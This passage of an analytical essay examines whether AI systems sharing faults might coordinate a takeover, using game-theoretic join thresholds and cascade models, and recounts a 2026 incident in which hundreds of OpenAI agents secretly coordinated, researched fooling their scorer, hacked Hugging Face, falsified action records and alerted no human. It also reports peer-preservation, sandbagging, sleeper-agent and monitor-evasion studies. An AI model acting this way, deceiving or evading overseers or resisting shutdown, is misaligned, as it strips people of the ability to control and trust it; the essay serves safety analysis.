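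The runs weren't fully independent, though. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. The models that never strayed may have been less capable rather than better behaved. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that all advanced models now have the same dispositions. They also show that copies of one model can behave differently, since Mythos 5 kept to the exercise in 34 of its 43 runs.

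### Cheating and the wish to remove human control

Nearly all of this evidence concerns cheating or recklessness on a task. In its incidents, Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. AISI concluded that its agents had strayed in order to solve the exercise, and none of them attacked AISI's systems or tried to break out of the protected environment.

A model that cheats only to finish a task would have no reason to disable a monitor when it has an easy, honest way to finish, whereas a model that aims to escape oversight would still have one. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving models simple tasks and an apparently unguarded chance to switch off their monitoring. AISI's runs give only a hint about which tendency was at work. Some agents strayed even though they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation,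 but the honest method may still have looked harder.

A shared tendency to cheat doesn't by itself give AI systems a common interest. Suppose one system writes code and another reviews it. If the reviewer is rewarded for finding real faults, it gains by exposing the writer's cheating. If it is rewarded for approving code quickly, both systems gain when the cheating stays hidden. The two systems could have the same character in both cases, and only the way the company rewards the reviewer would differ.

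Cheating can still lead to resistance to control, as in Christiano's first motive for a takeover. Anthropic's model trained on 80 faulty tasks did this on a small scale when it tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The blackmail test that Jose and Stastny used comes closer to measuring a general wish to avoid oversight, because the model earned no marks for code by preventing the new monitoring system. However, their model already did worse on that test after reading the documents about cheating, before it had learned to cheat, so it is hard to know how much of the result reflects an aim and how much the model's sense of what the scenario calls for.

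### When shared aims are most likely

A hospital might buy three AI systems from different suppliers so that they can check one another. If all three suppliers started from the same open base model, an unwanted aim in that model could be present in every product. If the suppliers also trained their systems on text from one larger model derived from the same base, the systems could acquire any of that model's traits through the text. Both would be much less likely, though not impossible, if the three base models were unrelated.

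The rewards that suppliers use in training matter as much as their choice of model. Their products are more likely to acquire the same unwanted aims if the suppliers use the same grader, release products faster than they can inspect the training, and train on tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The hospital could ask each supplier how often it finds such tasks and what it does about them. It could also have the products tested with varied instructions, because a trait that appears in 98% of answers in one setting may almost disappear in another.

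Even if all three systems had learned to cheat, the hospital could still give them the kind of opposing roles Drexler recommends, as long as people controlled the rewards and could confirm any reported faults themselves. If a fourth system trained the same way checked the reports instead, the hospital might reward all four for reporting that nothing was wrong.

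## Whether systems with the same fault would act together

AI systems that share an unwanted aim might each pursue it separately and get caught one at a time. A joint takeover would require many of them to act at about the same time, so each would have to judge whether enough others would join. Christiano compared this to a coup, and game theory makes the comparison more exact. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents acted together without authorisation.

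### Joining as a bet on the others

Suppose that joining a successful takeover is worth G to an AI system, joining a failed one costs it L, and staying out is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, joining pays on average when

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, a system should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90%. (This is Cotra's rule from earlier on a different scale, with L/(G + L) in place of her r.)

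A takeover's chance of success depends on how many systems join. Suppose 100 systems have the same fault, and a takeover succeeds only if at least 60 take part. If each system expects the rest to stay out, it stays out too, because it expects to fail alone. But if each expects all the rest to join, it expects to win and joins. Either expectation proves correct when all the systems share it, so both outcomes are stable, and game theorists call them equilibria. An operator who saw only good behaviour could not tell how close the systems were to joining.

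The result also depends on what happens to systems that stay out of a successful takeover. If the winners shared their gains with everyone, each system would do best to let the others take the risk. If the winners punished those who stayed out, systems would join more readily. A punishment of 40 would lower the required chance of success from 90% to about 64%.

A war or disaster could change several of these numbers at once. If it disabled many of the machines that people would use to fight back, 30 participants might be enough instead of 60. If people were about to replace a system anyway, it would have less to lose, and lowering L from 90 to 10 reduces the required chance of success to 50%. Giving AI systems more control over armies or power grids would also make success more likely for a given number of participants. A public shock also gives all the systems a reason to revise their predictions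 at the same moment, because each knows that the others have seen it.

### How one system can start or stop a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. In his model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others, called the person's threshold, have joined. If 100 people have thresholds running from 0 to 99, one for each number, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins next, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise by only 0.01, but the first person would riot alone because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to join.

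An AI system's threshold would be the number of participants at which it thought the chance of success was high enough for it to join. A company that measured only the average willingness of its AI systems to rebel couldn't tell which of Granovetter's two crowds they resembled. A failed revolt by one system would also be weak evidence that the others were loyal, since they might have joined if a second system had.

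Copies of one model in the same situation would have the same threshold for joining in, so either all of them would act or none would. If each of a hundred copies acts only once 50 others have, none starts. They stay inactive until something else brings the number of participants to 50 or makes them believe it has. If the threshold is 0, all of them start at once.

In this model, variety makes it less likely that one event will move every system, but more likely that some system will act first. Suppose 20 systems from different developers have thresholds from 0 to 19, and 80 copies of a popular model have a threshold of 20. The 20 systems join one after another, then the copies join, and all 100 take part. If the copies' threshold were 21, the cascade would stop at 20 participants.

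Granovetter's rioters can see one another, but AI systems in the early stages of a takeover would presumably hide from people, which might also hide them from potential allies. If they acted openly, people could respond before more systems joined. A slow cascade is therefore much easier to stop than one that takes seconds or spreads through a channel that only AI systems read.

### Why copies might choose alike

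Copies of a model might not need to communicate to act together. If they receive the same input and the software adds no randomness, they produce essentially the same output. A thousand copies that read the same report of a collapsing government could reach the same conclusion about what to do next.

A system that knew the others were copies of itself could treat its own choice as evidence of what they would choose. Suppose an attempt by all the copies would succeed 95% of the time, a smaller attempt would always fail, and a system would join only if it put the chance of success at 90% or more. An unrelated system that thought the others had a 60% chance of joining would estimate the chance of success at 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, and stay out. A copy that was certain the others would choose as it did would estimate 95% and join. To meet the 90% requirement, a copy would need to be at least about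 95% confident that the others would match its choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the others' choices. But the copies could make the same choice even if the reasoning is unsound, as long as they all make the same mistake.

In practice, copies often don't match that closely. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of 43 runs, so two runs picked at random would have matched about 67% of the time, mostly because both followed the rules. That is well below 95%, although copies might respond more uniformly to a dramatic event than to a long and varied exercise.

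A deeper objection is that the calculation assumes stable, far-sighted aims. An instance that wants only a good mark on today's task gains nothing from a takeover next year, so its G is zero. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, replies that even mostly short-sighted systems could make a later takeover possible by coordinating now. They might weaken a company's security, establish a lasting foothold inside it, or spread harmful ideas that future models pick up. Even so, a later system would need a reason to carry out the takeover.

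### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

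Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra had earlier described how a company's many copies of one model might take over.

The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task and was asking for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 more. Many of them also had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They could have passed just by submitting those answers, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check the record of their actions.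 But they believed that an automatic scorer would read that record and fail them for cheating, so they organised research into how to fool it.

The attack grew out of this research. Some agents thought Hugging Face's computers might hold information about the scorer, and early on 11 July one of them found a way to read files there. About 20% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours were taking part at that point, and the share quickly rose to more than 90%. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined soon after they arrived, although some participants may have stayed only briefly.

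That rise resembles one of Granovetter's cascades, but the discovery also gave each agent a reason to join regardless of what the others did. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
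| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to restart the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These reasons come from the text that a model writes before it acts, which may omit some of what influenced it. The researchers also didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The reasons suggest that most agents joined because they wanted the same information. Imitation seems to have played a smaller part. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond its instructions, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

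### Cooperation at an agent's own expense

Some of the joint research required an agent to risk its own task, for example by ending its run early so that others could learn what the scorer did next. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had little time left or believed they could no longer pass. These agents had almost nothing to lose, so the calculation above predicts that they would accept a small chance of success. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated before agreeing. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational." Another agent cancelled a risky experiment minutes before submitting its work, because the likely benefit to others no longer seemed worth the risk to its own score.

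Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding among the agents, although a group of self-interested strangers would normally include some who used everyone else's discoveries and contributed nothing. Most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare.

OpenAI's training may explain some of this. OpenAI says it usually meant to isolate its agents but let some delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. Unauthorised messaging also began before the July tests. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the origins of the attack to 7 May, and an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that contact with other agents helped a model score higher in training. If that is right, training directly rewarded joint action, and every copy of the resulting model inherited that tendency. The agents would then have had a common cause for cooperating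 as well as for cheating.

The agents still had to work at coordinating. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others developed rules for claiming, pausing or vetoing jobs, but the rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. Nearly all the participants were copies of one model, so identical weights did not make trust or coordination automatic.

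However, some agents seemed to make matching choices. Agents often understood very cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because the writer and the reader were similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Agents had also set up another message board a few hours before the main one, whose founder didn't know about it.

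The incident also bears on the objection about far-sighted aims. It shows that if new instances keep arriving with the same problem, a project can outlast the instances that work on it, even if none of them planned that far ahead. The agents worked for hours or days at most, but the agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and much more time, which then organised hundreds of others. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the software store, and new agents were exchanging messages again within about two days.

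That continuity had limits, because early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had gone by then. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who held back, and why nobody alerted OpenAI

Many agents recognised that nobody had authorised what they were doing, but this seldom stopped them. One concluded that another agent was acting maliciously and decided to stay away. Another kept using stolen login details but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The group could enforce an ethical limit on its members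 while breaking into a company.

No agent tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some of these thought that reporting wasn't their job. Some saw no way to contact anyone but didn't look for one. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as the proper authority.

Their silence is informative because there were so many of them. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.5% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them would stay silent is

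0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24%.

Either each agent was much less likely than that to report, or their decisions were not independent. Both may be true, since the agents had similar training and none saw an obvious person to tell. Drexler expects larger conspiracies to be more fragile because more members could expose them, but in this case none of the 1,200 potential informants made a report.

The figures may be unreliable because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, which were too long for people to read. Other instances of that model had taken part in the attack, so it might have shared the fault it was looking for. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they could not rule them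 out.

### From fooling a scorer to taking control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little to lose. An agent with an impossible task would fail unless it cheated, so even a small chance of success made cheating worthwhile. With G = 10 and L = 1, a system should join whenever it thinks the chance of success is above about 9%. A system that expected its developers to delete or retrain it after a failed revolt would have much more to lose. A single agent in the attack could also have found something useful alone, whereas the early participants in a coup lose unless enough others follow.

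The agents' aims were also compatible. A reliable trick for fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and the agent that found it could share it without losing anything. Agents competing for the same data centre would not have this reason to share.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with different weights could evidently cooperate, but OpenAI built both models, so the incident is not evidence that rival companies' systems would form an alliance.

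The figure of more than 90% describes only agents that had already chosen to spend hours using an unauthorised channel, so they were probably more willing than most to break rules. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents launched. But most of the others never found the board, so their absence from the attack doesn't show that they would have refused.

The agents also did not try very hard to escape human oversight. Wijk and colleagues found that they often tried to get past automatic security checks but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people. At least 96 agents faked parts of the record of their own actions, but these were all small tests that a reader could easily spot. Better versions of the same methods could mislead a human investigator as well as a scorer. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful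 in other circumstances.

For the tests, OpenAI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the activity. This may be true, but detecting the activity wouldn't make the model less inclined to join in.

Agents have also coordinated outside OpenAI. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* compares the attack with two other cases. One appears to be the malicious-code episode from AISI's exercise. In the other, human hackers divided a spying campaign among several agents to get around the safeguards. Anderson concludes that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its individual members. The spying campaign is the clearest example, because people planned it and no agent had to decide to join a conspiracy.

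### Experiments on coordinating without a plan

Two people who need to meet in an unfamiliar city and can't call each other may both go to the main railway station. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI, using coordination games from earlier research on people.

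Focal points, or obvious choices, could help AI systems act on the same day without discussing it. Two systems that each picked a random day of the year would agree 0.3% of the time. If 70 of a hundred systems instead chose the same obvious day, such as the day a war began, that would be enough for the takeover imagined above, which required 60.

Language models seem to be good at coordinating. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) cites several studies in which they reliably settled on conventions that stood out. In one of them, Ashery and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired models and rewarded both if they picked the same name from a list. Each model was shown only its own recent results, yet the whole population came to use one name. A small group that always chose a different name could sometimes get everyone to switch, much as a few rioters can set off a whole crowd in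 Granovetter's model.

Choosing a name is a very easy case, though, because both models have the goal of agreeing and a failed attempt has little consequence for them. The same *Note* cites preliminary work on independent agents that must arrive at compatible schemes. Their success seems to depend on shared records, repeated contact and common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows something and knows that the others know it too. The Hugging Face attackers had all three, because they could read the same board for days and knew that other agents were reading it. Systems run by separate companies would usually have less shared information and contact, unless they used the same public website or software.

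### Experiments on protecting other models

A takeover would also be easier if AI monitors were reluctant to expose other AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model and gave it a task that could lead to the other's shutdown. They never asked it to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did so by making deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to comply, or trying to copy the other model's weights to safety.

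The highest rate the researchers observed was 99%, but this was not the typical rate. Models protected cooperative peers more often, though they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present, so two systems that each behaved well alone might behave worse together.

It is unclear why the models did this. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that they might be imitating the human instinct to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AI systems. Solidarity would make an alliance against people more likely, whereas a general aversion to harm might make the same models refuse to attack people. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same chance to protect a human worker from dismissal and seeing whether it broke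 as many rules.

Protecting a peer also requires much less than joining a coup, because a monitor can give a misleading report without wanting power or expecting others to rebel. But a tendency to protect peers, like a shared blind spot, could let a few misaligned systems go unreported. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern only loosely, because most of the agents that stayed silent seem never to have considered telling anyone.

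### Conditions that favour joint action

Joint action is most likely among copies of one model that meet the same problem at the same time and can communicate without people noticing. It is even more likely if their training rewarded them for helping one another. Systems from different developers would have more trouble predicting each other, so they would depend more on a visible signal or a record that all could read.

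Companies can easily change some of these conditions. OpenAI's agents got no credit for saying that a task was impossible. If they had earned full credit for reporting this honestly, many of them would have had no reason to look for a way to cheat. Companies can also give agents a simple way to alert a person and reward them for using it. Building some of the agents on a different model would make it less likely that all of them stay silent, for the same reason that Drexler wants independent critics.

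Other conditions are harder to change because they are useful. Companies want agents that share information, divide up work and carry on where others left off, and the attackers used these abilities. Separating agents completely would make an attack like this one much harder, but it would also make them worse at ordinary projects.

The consequences of failure matter most where AI systems already have a great deal of power. A system would have good reason to wait if a revolt needed hundreds of others to succeed and the system would lose everything if it failed. It would have much less reason to wait if a few systems could win, or if it expected people to shut it down anyway. A government that responded to a crisis by announcing that it would soon replace all its AI systems could therefore provoke the joint action it feared, unless it first cut off their access to whatever they would need to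 resist.

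## Whether smaller failures would give a usable warning

People could prevent a correlated failure if smaller failures came first and showed them what was wrong. They would be much less likely to prevent it if AI systems behaved well until they could take control, or if developers saw the early failures but fixed the wrong thing. Christiano worries about both possibilities, although he is fairly optimistic that researchers will recognize the problem in advance.

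### Why early failures might be enough

Engineering often improves through accidents. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure inside until it burst from metal fatigue. Manufacturers then changed how they designed and tested cabins.

AI researchers have an advantage over those investigators, because they can often rerun a failed system many times under slightly different conditions. Christiano himself expects clear experimental evidence of misalignment in advance. If training tends to produce systems that tamper with their scores, researchers should be able to see this in a laboratory while the systems are too weak to do much harm.

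The comparison with metal fatigue is limited because an AI system, unlike metal, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers also usually respond to a failure with more training, which changes the system they are trying to understand.

### What a penalty might teach

Christiano gave the example of a logistics system caught tampering with its delivery reports. Penalising it may teach it to stop tampering, or to tamper only when nobody can find out.

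A harsher penalty doesn't settle which lesson the system learns. Say that undetected tampering gains the system 1 point, detected tampering costs it 9, and auditors detect a fraction c of cases. Tampering at random pays only if

(1 − c) − 9c > 0,

so auditors who catch more than 10% of cases make it a losing strategy. But a system that can tell which cases they will miss gains from those, however large the penalty for the rest. If auditors keep improving and the system keeps adapting, it may end up misbehaving only when people can no longer correct it. In Christiano's scenario, many systems would reach that point together.

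Passing more tests is weak evidence of the better lesson if the system recognises the tests. Imagine that researchers see a 10% chance that the system has learned to wait. They give it n chances to misbehave, and a waiting system would mistake each one for a real opportunity with probability q. If it behaves well every time, the odds that it is waiting fall to

(1/9) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, 100 tests lower the probability from 10% to about 4%, and 500 tests lower it to less than 0.1%. If the system recognises every test, q is zero and even a million tests leave the probability at 10%. Researchers therefore gain more from making tests realistic than from running many unrealistic ones.

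Christiano also pointed out in *What failure looks like* that if people are good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. Without that warning, governments might not pay for an expensive solution.

### Experiments on which lesson models learn

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train this kind of behaviour away. They taught OpenAI's model o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across more than 180 environments unlike those used in training.

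The researchers couldn't rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognized the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of this, and more when the researchers made them less aware.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that penalising misbehaviour can teach a model to hide it rather than stop. The researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular signal appeared, then found other prompts that provoked the same behaviour and penalised it. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still did so when they saw the real signal. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a model cheated on programming tasks without having been deliberately trained to, and often admitted it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. When researchers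 penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating.

The experiments show that penalties can teach models to conceal a problem, especially when developers penalise its visible sign, although none of these models was waiting for a chance to take control. Developers may also teach a model to evade a monitor if they use the monitor's verdicts as a training score. The model learns nothing from a monitor that only stops a run.

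### Telling a mistake from a motive

Recognising a warning is difficult even when a model misbehaves openly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate AI misbehaviour, imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, the company could block destructive commands until a person approves them. If the model was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around this safeguard, and the company would need much more expensive protections.

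The essay describes ten alarming cases that had more innocent explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs of one test, but in only 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals. Other models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish maths problems, but stopped once they were told clearly that shutdown took priority. Gemini models sometimes recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then deliberately misbehaved. A model that recognises a test can therefore look worse than it is, as well as better.

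Investigators can test a suspected motive by changing the situation. In one of the essay's examples, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked it. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions and got around the check. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work. The researchers then let it choose how thoroughly someone would review the result. A model trying to hide its shortcut should have preferred a less thorough review, but Kimi showed no such preference. The researchers concluded that it really was avoiding work and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though the model might have recognised the test.

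These methods would work worst on capable misaligned models, the systems that matter most. According to the essay, such a model is likely to act when it has a plausible innocent explanation, and observers who remember the ten earlier cases would have good reason to believe that explanation.

### The signs OpenAI missed

There were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents' activity crashed the shared software store. Security staff removed stolen login details, rebuilt the store and let the hacking tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the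 attack until 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting.

The training records also contained warning signs. When OpenAI searched them after the attack, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had then reinforced the cheating. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking tests, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

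Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* says that the companies and testers took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to notice each of the incidents known by early August. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says that the institute's 2025 exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI laboratory had already shown that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI could do.

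The July case supports the optimists in one respect. The agents did not wait for a perfect opportunity, and they left thousands of messages that people could read. The warning failed because nobody with the authority to stop the tests put the evidence together.

### Whether July was the last warning

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it a turning point. Cotra (2026) was more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Before helping to investigate the attack, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several others. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expected AI to keep improving extremely fast and was not sure that people would get another warning before it was too late.

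Her strongest evidence is that the agents tried to falsify their own records. If later agents are better at falsifying theirs, people may see less of the next incident than they saw of this one.

OpenAI offered a more hopeful reading. In a test it built after the attack, adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made the model attack computer systems over 100 times less often in some cases. Others blamed the hacking tests, which included many impossible tasks and so encouraged cheating more than a task like booking a flight would. But companies also give AI systems difficult jobs in ordinary work, so the incident is still relevant, even if this explanation makes it less typical.

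Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, because nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Warnings have continued since her essay. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had misbehaved in tests. These events were smaller, and two months is too short to refute her, but they count against the idea that AI systems had already learned to hide all misbehavior until they could take over.

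### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system for all such training, and for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

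An hour is much better than eight weeks, but agents can do a lot in that time. In July, when the message board was new, they posted about 400 messages an hour.

OpenAI also expanded its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It began building training exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted hacking tests by outside companies and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

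The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in an early OpenAI test modelled on the July attack, the new model GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority, even without the usual safeguards, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to stay within its authority, but the result would look the same if it had recognised the test. OpenAI at least looked for the second explanation, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on whether the model reasons about how people grade it and whether it only pretends to share their aims.

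GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model it was meant to succeed. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. The cancellation is the clearest case of a company acting on a warning before releasing a model to the public. It also shows that a good result from one model doesn't guarantee that the next will behave well.

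After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their test environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate despite their isolation. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

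Outside testers were less reassuring about the monitors. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the testers had not verified this. By then, OpenAI's wider review had led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A METR researcher had also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, according to METR's *Updates* (2026).

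### Who gets to find the cause

A week after OpenAI admitted its agents were responsible for the attack, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the training that produced the agents' motives and check whether the developer's fixes address those motives.

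METR says that to answer these questions, investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also train models without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The inquiry into the July attack was far more limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied a single week of activity. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model and locked it away, which may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant they couldn't run the model to test how it would behave under other conditions. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI set these terms. OpenAI's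 explanation of how training caused the behaviour is detailed and plausible, but because of these limits, outsiders haven't confirmed it.

Some critics want investigators who don't need a company's permission. Common Dreams reports a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a US federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Like the board, it could compel documents and testimony, and it could work with outside experts such as METR. Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a law requiring companies to report containment failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also covers near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. These matter especially here because the message board seen in May had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

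By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm it already did business with, as its first evaluator and agreed to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that other evaluators had argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic also gave METR's researchers access similar to an employee's, and METR was investigating Anthropic's own break-ins. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the step but thought a team of six could examine only a small part of such a company's work.

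### Whether the fixes reach the shared causes

Most of the quickest changes address what the agents did. Better isolation closes the routes they used, and monitoring should catch similar activity sooner. Both help whatever the agents' motives, but Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle". In six months, agents with the same motives will be better at finding holes.

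Rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible addresses an underlying cause of cheating, as does Anthropic's effort to find faulty training tasks. The two companies' models had misbehaved in different ways, but both companies traced part of the problem to tasks or rewards that encouraged cheating. This suggests a common cause, which other developers could look for before they have an incident.

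Nothing requires AI companies to respond to a smaller failure. Each company decides for itself when to pause, what to change and when to resume. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development whenever it can't make a system safe enough, but OpenAI also judges whether it has reached that point. Cotra wants developers and governments to agree on minimum standards for training models not to cheat, and to enforce them uniformly.

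The new defences could also create a shared fault. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defenders come from the same base model as the agents they watch, or learned from the same faulty rewards, they may excuse the behaviour they are supposed to report. Wijk and colleagues saw a mild form of this when the model analysing the July records adopted the attackers' point of view. A company could reduce the risk by using a competitor's model for some monitoring and having people check a random sample of records that neither model flagged.
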